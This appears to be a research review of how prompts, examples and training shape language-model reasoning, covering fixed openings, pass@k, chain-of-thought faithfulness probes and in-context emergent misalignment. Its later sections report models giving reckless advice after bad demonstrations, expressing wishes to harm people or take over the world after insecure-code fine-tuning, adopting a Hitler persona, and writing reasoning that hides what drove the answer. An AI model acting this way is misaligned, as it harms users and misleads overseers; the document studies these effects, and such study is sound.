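Olmo's responses grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 with the fixed opening, so the extra length might have caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this in several ways. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as those that began with "Okay", but scored lower than no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut every response off at the same length before scoring, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

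Replacing "Okay" with a random token after the blank line did not work either. Accuracy was between 33% and 47%, although the responses were longer than those with "Okay". The blank line alone scored 76.6%, but the model followed it with "Okay" 95% of the time.

Inserting "Okay" helped only early in the response. Accuracy was about 70% when the word began the first or second paragraph, but 23–30% when it began any of the third to sixth paragraphs, compared with 38% without it. The word apparently helps by starting the model on a certain kind of response, which it can't do once another kind is well under way. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of responses with the fixed opening, but in only 5% of those with the opening "To", which leads to a textbook style of solution.

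### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The training text explains "Okay". The late part of Olmo's training included many machine-written examples of long reasoning, and 83% of them began with that word. Base models like Olmo have therefore been trained on a good deal of text that resembles a reasoning model's output, much more than the base models of 2020 were.

To show that this caused the effect, Wang and colleagues edited the training text and trained the model again from an intermediate stage. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another they made the same replacement, then put "Okay," where short question-and-answer documents had the label "Question:". The MATH-500 results in the table are lower overall than those above because these models trained on only a tenth as much text in this stage.

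| Training text | Supplied opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | "Chicken" | 2.4% |
| "okay" replaced with "chicken" | "Chicken" | 37.2% |
| "okay" replaced with "chicken" | "Okay" | 38.3% |
| The same, with "Okay," in place of "Question:" | "Okay" | 0.2% |

After the first edit, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". The model still used the word for the bird and the food elsewhere.

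"Okay" still worked as an opening after the first edit, probably because the model had learned to associate it with reasoning at an earlier stage of training. But the probability that the model would write it after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about five in ten million. A million samples would probably not contain one response that began with it, yet the model continued from it as well as before. This result cleanly separates how likely a model is to begin a response in a certain way from what it can do once it has begun.

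After the second edit, "Okay" no longer led the model to solve the problem it was given. It wrote a new question instead, which is why it scored 0.2%. The model trained on unedited text did something similar when it had to begin with "Chicken". Given a problem about factorisation, it made up one about chicken nuggets. When the released version of Olmo had to begin with "Problem", it restated the task and listed the steps of a solution without calculating anything, and scored 6.3%.

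A fixed opening therefore moves a model towards whatever usually followed that opening in training, whether careful reasoning or a different task. The results are strong evidence that these cues draw on learned behaviour, and equally strong evidence against the claim that cues only move a model towards correct answers. Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of opening changed how often the base model refused harmful and harmless requests.

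Instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. "Think duck duck goose" then raised accuracy from 6% to 17%, while "Think step by step" gave 15%. An instruction can evidently work without describing what the model should do. This doesn't show that an instruction's meaning never matters, and neither phrase helped very much, since accuracy stayed low with both.

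### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers have had much the same argument about reinforcement learning, which, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. They disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more likely to show. Much of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes Yue and colleagues' (2025) finding that models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when allowed many. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on their 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, the trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 256 attempts, they scored 61.4% and 61.6%.

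In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterward. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model and got at least one correct answer for all 29.

Fixed openings produce a similar pattern on MATH-500. Olmo's opening raised pass@1 by 36 points but pass@16 only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so 16 samples without it already included a correct answer to nearly every problem the model could solve with it. The pattern is weaker on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the fixed opening raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%.

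When k is large, a model can score well through lucky guesses, an objection Qu also raises. Even on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone who guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A model that could narrow the range a little would do better still, without solving the problem. Researchers can check for this by reading the reasoning that led to the correct answers. According to a summary by Cai and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning when the measure covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

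Luck probably explains little of Du and colleagues' result, at most a few of the 29 problems. GSM8K answers are open-ended numbers, so guesses would rarely be right, but the base model answered these problems correctly in 23.5% of single samples. With 16 samples per problem, its pass rate was 91%.

The other main reply is that the training method determines whether new problems become solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on how ordinary reinforcement learning works. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore least able to help with the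 problems that would extend what the model can solve.

Cai and colleagues got around this in three rounds of training. In each round, they took 256 samples per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, 226 of the 538 problems the models had originally failed became solvable.

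However, the total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so 38 problems that had been solved before no longer were. Drawing another 256 samples would produce some changes in both directions by chance. The starting scores also look too low for some of the models. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, which suggests that something in the set-up, perhaps a length limit, kept it from finishing its answers. Because a stronger model wrote some of the solutions, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

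Qu tested that more directly with an artificial task in which the experimenter controlled what each model had learned. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own, but even with 64 attempts they never solved a test problem that combined the two. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of them. The third, Gemma-3-1B, improved to 47.6% on a single attempt. Before that training, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so it had a few successes to learn from.

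Training on a hundred worked combinations was enough to change this for the other two. Qwen3-1.7B then solved 18% of the test problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised that figure to 48% and the model's single-attempt score from 6% to 45%. It therefore made some problems solvable that the model had not solved in 64 attempts, although the model could already perform both operations and lacked only a way to combine them.

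## Measuring the answer before and during the reasoning

Sampling many responses shows which answers a model can reach, but not whether the reasoning in any one response affected its answer. A model may compute an answer as it processes the question and then generate reasoning that supports it. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*. If all reasoning were post-hoc, chain-of-thought would hardly change the probability of any answer.

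Researchers study how a model's answer relates to its reasoning in three ways. They cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. They remove the reasoning, or put a mistake in it, and see whether the answer changes. Or they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the coming answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The first two methods change the text that comes before the answer, so they test whether the answer depends on that text. A probe changes nothing and tests only whether the answer can be predicted from the activations.

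### Cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes

The first two methods come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained to act as an assistant. For each question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each piece off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its final answer at each point.

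The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The model multiplied these figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%, which was not one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% and the question still gave the figure as 24%.

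The table compares how much the answers depended on the reasoning with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The dependence score is roughly the share of cut-off points at which stopping the reasoning early changed the model's final answer.

| Questions | Dependence on the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
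| LogiQA, logic | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag, completing a text | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA, school science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA had the second-highest dependence score, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. The reasoning must have turned right answers into wrong ones almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

Like Wei and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the benefit of the reasoning did not come from information hidden in the phrasing. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

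### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the model's activations before it had written anything. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from facts about an ordering, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

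Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activations at that final colon. To build it, Cox and colleagues sorted 500 training questions by the model's eventual answer, then subtracted the average activations for "no" from the average for "yes". The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with that direction.

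Cox and colleagues measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model. The last two columns show how often the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with misleading reasoning.

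| Task | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Changed by removal | Changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The probe was nearly perfect on anachronisms, where reasoning barely improved accuracy, and weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised it by 24 points. This fits the theoretical argument that some problems need written steps, although the probe did much better than guessing even on logical deduction.

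The near-perfect score also shows that the probe predicted the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Gemma 2 9B was right about anachronisms only 87.8% of the time. A probe that predicted only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.88, assuming the model's mistakes were evenly spread.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Each percentage is based on 50 responses that were originally correct. The larger exception is Gemma 2 9B on sports, where removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers even though the probe could predict them well.

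A need for reasoning can't fully explain that 52%. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, Gemma was wrong on only 22% of the sports questions. Even if reasoning had corrected all of those, they would make up only a quarter of the answers Gemma got right with reasoning. The ellipsis itself probably disrupted some answers, because it appeared where every example in the prompt had reasoning.

The removal test could also underestimate the effect of reasoning. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 72.4% when answering directly and 83.2% with reasoning, yet removal changed none of its 50 answers. Cox and colleagues point out that the worked examples included reasoning in the removal test but not in the test of direct accuracy. Reading those examples may have improved the model's answer before it wrote any reasoning of its own. If so, part of the apparent benefit of writing out the steps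 comes from the examples.

### Why an early answer can still be overturned

To create the misleading reasoning, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits to a model's own correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, the edits changed 52% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model. Yet those answers were almost perfectly predictable before any reasoning, and removing the reasoning changed few of them.

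Both can be true because the probability of an answer is a sum over reasoning paths. Suppose a model's reasoning supports "yes" on 98% of attempts, and the model answers "yes" in 99% of those. On the other 2%, its reasoning supports "no", and it answers "no" in 70% of those. Its overall chance of answering "yes" is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 98%, so a probe could predict the answer reliably. But an experimenter who always supplied the reasoning for "no" would get "no" 70% of the time.

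A predictable answer therefore shows that the model favours that answer before it reasons. The final answer may still depend heavily on the reasoning, if the model usually writes reasoning that agrees with its initial preference. The probe's score also doesn't show how hard it is to change the answer. The answers about social acceptability and anachronisms were about equally predictable, but misleading reasoning changed only 10–38% of those about social acceptability.

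Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction found by the probe affected the answer. They added it to the activations at every token after the prompt, and this changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model also changed its reasoning to fit the new answer. In one case, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In another case, its answer contradicted its reasoning. It correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit but then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

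This is good evidence that the direction matters to the answer, but weaker evidence that the answer was set in advance. The intervention continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly. It also often damaged the reasoning. GPT-5-mini classified 200 of the resulting wrong answers, 108 of them as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow.

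The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were much less predictable than those of the other models on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction changed its answers no more often than adding a random direction.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions. A probe that read one token at a time did no better than guessing, so they trained one that combined the activations from all the text up to that point.

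They compared this probe with two other methods. One interrupted the reasoning and forced an answer. The other gave the unfinished reasoning to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On the hard science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was less clear for GPT-OSS, where the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

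On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change.

Reasoning did change the answer to a question about what a line of code would output in Python 3. The model first favored the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions. It corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

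Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "performative", which suggests more than their measurements show. Gemini could decline to name an answer if the text did not contain one, and reasoning normally discusses a question before giving an answer. The gap shows that the text had not yet revealed which answer the model was leaning toward, but the model may still have been checking that answer.

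Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in the model's answer was at least 90% throughout. Steps of these three kinds made up 2.0% of all steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. The researchers found no consistent order between these steps and changes in the probe's prediction.

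The probe's confidence was a good guide to whether its prediction was right, so it could be used to decide when to stop the reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on the recall questions reduced the number of tokens by 68%, and stopping at 80% confidence on the science questions reduced it by half. In both cases, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy, so the reasoning that was cut had made only a small difference to how often it answered correctly.

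The probe could also predict answers to the recall questions earlier in the reasoning when the model was larger. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe was accurate almost from the start. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it out.

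### How the probability moves during reasoning

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step, to detect amplification as well as reversal. It tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly ones on which chain-of-thought usually improves accuracy only slightly.

Three of the models were instruction-tuned, two were reasoning models, and three were *distilled* models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. The questions were chosen because reasoning seldom helps with them, yet reasoning changed the initial answer in 25% of cases for the instruction-tuned models, 24% for the reasoning models and 65% for the distilled ones. When reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to change it to the correct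 one.

In the instruction-tuned models, the probability of the final answer usually changed little during the reasoning, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. In the distilled models it rose, often sharply and near the end. In QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models, it changed noticeably even when the answer stayed the same.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the late rise in the answer's probability in distilled models means all the earlier reasoning was necessary. But the last step of the reasoning often states the answer, and the probability would then rise simply because the model could read it there.

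The 65% figure may also be too high. To find the initial answer, the experimenters had to interrupt models trained to reason first. Boppana and colleagues found that in distilled models, the probe's predictions improved during the reasoning while the forced answers did not. A forced answer can therefore fail to reflect information already present in the activations.

Even if the probability of the answer does not change during the reasoning, the model might have used the reasoning to check alternatives and rule them out.

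The effect of reasoning on the answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning accurately explains it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sometimes added a hint to the question that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. In some distilled models, the reasoning led step by step to the professor's option without mentioning the professor. In the reasoning models, that option was likely from the start and stayed likely, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In experiments on deception, too, a model's reasoning may not predict what it does.

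Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the removal test into a measure of probability. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason. Their *necessity* score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The score is zero if removing the reasoning makes no difference, and it approaches one as the answer becomes impossible without the reasoning. It can therefore also reflect amplification.

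The necessity score is a poor measure of how much the probability changes. If the probability of an answer falls from 99% to 90% without reasoning, the score is 0.83, but a much larger drop from 60% to 30% gives a score of only 0.40. An answer can therefore have a high necessity score even if the model would very likely have given it without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues calculated a second score by replacing the reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task. Like the rows of dots, this tests whether the content of the reasoning matters. They checked both scores on models they had trained to reason in unhelpful ways, for example by giving them the answer in the prompt and training them to write out reasoning anyway.

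### When the first answer is strong

If a model starts with a strong leaning toward one answer, this may affect both the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare this with the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and took the probabilities of each model's direct answers as its initial belief, which counts as strong when one option has most of the probability.

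Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When Mistral strongly favored an answer before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, focused on one answer, and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model would have given directly. If that answer was wrong, chain-of-thought usually failed to correct it.

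Reasoning helped more on algebra problems, where a model can't easily recall the answer, than on commonsense questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on AQuA from 29.1% to 48.0%, but lowered Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%.

Wan and colleagues had one model answer with reasoning written by another, to separate writing the reasoning from using it. They selected questions where the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model would have given directly. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo followed Mistral's reasoning 50% of the time when its own belief was strong, 64% when it was moderate and 78% when it was weak. When Mistral answered with OLMo's reasoning, the figures were 51%, 72% and 83%.

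A strong belief thus makes a reversal less likely without ruling it out. But "confirmation bias" may be the wrong name for some of this resistance. A model is often confident because its answer is correct, and in that case it should not follow another model's reasoning to a wrong answer. The experiment measured whether the model followed the reasoning, correct or not.

### What the probe may be reading

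A model often writes several possible answers in its reasoning before settling on one. Just before it writes one of them, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe may therefore be detecting the next word rather than the final answer, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

They tested this with artificial puzzles with several possible answers. They chose points just before the first wrong candidate appeared in the reasoning, when the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, not much better than the 18.6% expected from guessing.

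The probe could read the final answer only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time 16 tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Some models also seem to have needed written steps to solve these puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B scored 18% when it had to answer directly, no better than guessing, and 51% with reasoning.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own baseline by 23. The final-answer probe performed well above its baseline even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%.

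The two experiments used different models, questions and probes, so they can't show what caused the difference. But the difference resembles the one Cox and colleagues found between anachronisms and logical deduction. The objection about the next word is also weaker against their probe, because it read the activations before the reasoning began, when the model was not about to name an answer.

Experiments on actions give mixed results too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Changing the activations along the direction they had found reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

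In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, the decision became readable much later. Over the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 of a classifier that used only the text. It rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the activations may have just reflected a decision the model had already written down. The low earlier scores suggest that the decision was still open for most of the reasoning, unless the probe missed information stored in another form.

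## Examples that change a model's conduct on unrelated questions

Accuracy scores and probes can only be used when a question has a definite answer. There is no correct answer to how to cope with loneliness after moving abroad, so examples can't make one more likely, but they can still change the kind of advice a model gives. The clearest test is to fill the prompt with bad answers about one subject and then ask about something else.

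### From fine-tuning to examples alone

A narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) first saw this after fine-tuning. In their experiment, as described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests led it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* presents emergent misalignment as one case of a wider pattern, in which training on very narrow data changes a model's behaviour far beyond that data.

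Afonin and colleagues (2026) then reported that examples in the prompt can produce emergent misalignment without changing the model's weights. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's team explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first strengthened the effect.

The earlier prompts presented the bad answers as an assistant's replies and then left a space for the next reply. Liu and colleagues saw that the effect could therefore have come from the model's exposure to harmful text or from its being prompted to continue in the same way.

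### The same bad advice as demonstrations and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice about money or extreme sports, taken from public datasets. In one condition, the answers appeared as demonstrations, each after the question it replied to. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as extracts from documents, without the questions. The model then answered 64 questions on subjects from philosophy to making money quickly. The researchers did this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each type of advice, which gave 640 responses per condition.

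Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

Some of the 64 questions were close to the subject of the bad advice, so Liu and colleagues also analysed a strict subset of 35 that excluded any question related to money, physical danger, health, crime or people in acute distress. They chose the 35 without looking at the responses.

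| Questions | Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | Money | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| All 64 | Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Strict subset of 35 | Money | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Strict subset of 35 | Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

On the full set, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 points for money and 31.6 for sports. For each subject, the gap was in the same direction in all ten sets of answers, though it ranged from 11 to 44 points.

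One of the questions was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. When the prompt presented the text as demonstrations, Gemini advised the person to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. When it presented the same text as documents, Gemini described the feeling as normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The gap between demonstrations and documents also appears in human labels, so it is not an artefact of the automatic judge. Two people labelled 320 of the responses without knowing which condition each came from, and a third person settled the six on which they disagreed. For advice about money, 31.3% of responses were labelled misaligned after demonstrations and none after documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

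In a run with no examples, none of 256 responses was misaligned, so the bad advice after demonstrations is close to new behaviour rather than an amplification of existing behaviour. The effect also varied between questions, which the average does not show. With advice about money, the model gave more misaligned responses after demonstrations than after documents on only 21 of the 35 strictly unrelated questions. On those 21, nearly half the responses after demonstrations were misaligned, so bad advice had probably become the usual response to some of them.

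### Why the documents had no effect

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, such as their layout and whether they include the original questions. Liu and colleagues varied these features separately, using the same eight answers about money.

| How the eight bad answers appeared | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
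| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout made no difference by itself. What mattered was whether the prompt presented the bad answers as conduct to continue.

Gemini needed both the reckless advice and a reason to continue from it. When Liu and colleagues kept the request to continue but replaced the reckless advice with sensible advice of the same length, Gemini produced no misaligned responses. With reckless advice about either subject, 54.3% of its responses on the strict subset were misaligned.

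Misalignment also disappeared when Gemini received a system message, a higher-priority instruction from the developer, to treat the material as untrusted evidence. Without that message, requests to continue the bad advice produced misaligned responses 40–56% of the time. With it, they produced none in 105 responses for each combination of subject and type of request. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to bypass the message.

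### Most of the other models resisted

xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini. Its rate of misaligned responses was 10.9 points higher with demonstrations of bad financial advice than with documents, and 12.5 points higher with demonstrations that stated false beliefs. When the prompt asked Grok to continue in the manner of the bad financial advice, 35.2% of its responses were misaligned if the advice appeared in its own earlier replies, but only 1.0% if an external tool had supplied it. Gemini followed the advice about equally often from either source.

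Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses, but Liu and colleagues sampled only 32 responses per condition from them. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the test could have missed an effect as small as Kimi's, though it does rule out one as large as Gemini's. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

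Giving Gemini more examples did not make it more misaligned. When the examples came from one set of financial advice, about 40% of its coherent responses were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, but only 7.8% were after 64, as refusals became more common. The longer prompts also contained different examples, so the number of examples alone may not explain the decline.

Emergent misalignment from examples is thus a large effect in one model and a modest one in another, and it may not occur in most. These results refute the general claim that examples move a model only towards good answers, but they are not enough to estimate how a typical model behaves.

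### Examples that make a base model act as an assistant

Examples can also improve conduct. Without them, a base model may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Marks and colleagues note that Askell and colleagues (2021) made a base model behave as a rudimentary assistant by putting 14 helpful conversations in the prompt.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models with only three examples and a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The example answers were friendly and well organised, and one responded to a request for ways to torture a friend who had stolen money. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 4.74 and 4.67. The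 base version of Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its tuned version, at 4.33 compared with 4.47.

The safety scores, from 200 harmful requests, come closer to testing conduct on unrelated questions. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 with a bare template and 4.88 with the description and one example about renewable energy. But the description itself called for harmlessness, so the example may have contributed little. Plain examples without the description or the careful style raised Llama-2-7B's safety score only from 1.57 to 1.97.

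Lin and colleagues also compared a tuned version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the tuned model wrote the token that the base model rated most likely. Most of the large differences involved stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However" and "sorry". They conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model an assistant's style, and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

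The percentage understates the difference between the models. At each position, the base model had everything the tuned model had written so far, so it could easily match the rest of a refusal once the refusal had begun. A single word such as "sorry" can also determine whether a response helps or refuses, so changing a few tokens can greatly change conduct.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found limits to what the examples achieve in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used the same prompt on more models and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 out of 10, compared with 8.99 for the released model. Most of the gap came from the second turn, where the base model scored 5.04 and the released model 9.03. The examples contained no second turns, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn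 score from 5.31 to 6.44. Additional single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, under greedy decoding, three examples raised the score of one base model, Mistral-7B, only from 6.61 to 7.00. Its score depended heavily on the temperature without examples but was good at almost every setting with them. This looks like amplification, because acting as an assistant was often already the model's most likely response and the examples made that behavior more reliable.

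### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both directions. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and professional advisers. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each reply attributed to the Assistant is evidence about what sort of character it is. Someone who recommends gambling one's savings is more likely than most people to be reckless about other things. As in the earlier example of the flatterers, a few replies could change how likely the model is to simulate each character it learned in pretraining.

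This would explain why the documents had no effect, since quoting bad advice reveals little about a person's character. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel in fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code no longer makes it broadly misaligned if the user's message explicitly asks for such code, because complying with a request isn't evidence of malice.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with individually harmless facts. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's birthplace, habits and musical tastes, without his name. After about six facts, the model abruptly began identifying itself as Hitler. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

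Those facts contained no bad advice, so the model could not have copied its conduct from them and had to draw Hitler's views from its training. But up to 90 examples that used old names for birds, or that concerned German cities or Israeli dishes, produced almost no change of character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples change a model's character only when they point to a coherent character who is well represented in the training text.

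That result is also a problem for the explanation. Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on old bird names led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. If examples and fine-tuning both select characters, we might have expected 90 examples to have some of the same effect.

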